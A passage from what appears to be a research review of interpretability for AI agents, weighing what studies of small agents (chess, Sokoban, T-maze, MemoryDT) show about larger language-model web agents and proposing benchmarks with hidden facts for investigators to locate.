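Aghzal and colleagues also had trouble constructing matched runs. Removing the agent's chosen action led to an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then diverged. Small agents' runs diverge too, but an investigator can restore the simulator and the hidden state before each edit, which isn't possible on a live website. Saved copies of the websites would remove part of the problem, even with a model of the same size.

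### Small agents as test beds

Supporters of small agents value them mainly for developing methods. Jenner and colleagues describe chess as a compromise between realism and practicality, and suggest using networks like Leela to study the risks of learned optimization. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* makes a similar case for small transformer agents like MemoryDT.

The larger studies partly support this view, because several problems seen in small agents reappeared. A direction could predict an error without explaining it, strong edits had erratic effects, and a second copy of a memory hid the effect of damaging the first. A researcher who had seen these problems in a corridor agent would know which controls to add.

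Skeptics can argue that small agents are easy to explain partly because researchers choose simple tasks for them. Aghzal and colleagues note that most successful explanations of language models also come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that networks can do arithmetic with separate shortcuts rather than one general procedure. If larger models often work this way, looking for a clean algorithm like the Sokoban agent's could be a mistake. The microprocessor study also suggests that familiar methods can find plausible patterns without explaining how a system works.

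In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures. They also list transferring methods to networks other than transformers as an open problem, so methods developed on language models may not work on recurrent agents.

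Present evidence supports transferring methods much more strongly than transferring mechanisms. Even between the 4-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen-3, the memory circuits changed enough to weaken a test that had worked well. The difference in size from small agents is far larger, as the 14-billion-weight model has about 200,000 times as many weights as the recurrent layer of the Endless T-Maze LSTM.

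Intermediate systems would help show where methods stop working. Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks in which researchers know what caused an agent's failure, and small language-model agents on simulated websites could provide them. An experimenter could put a fact in the agent's notes, its context or, through extra training, its weights, and then ask an investigator who hasn't been told where it is to find it. Putting the same fact in two places would test whether the investigator's method can detect a backup copy.
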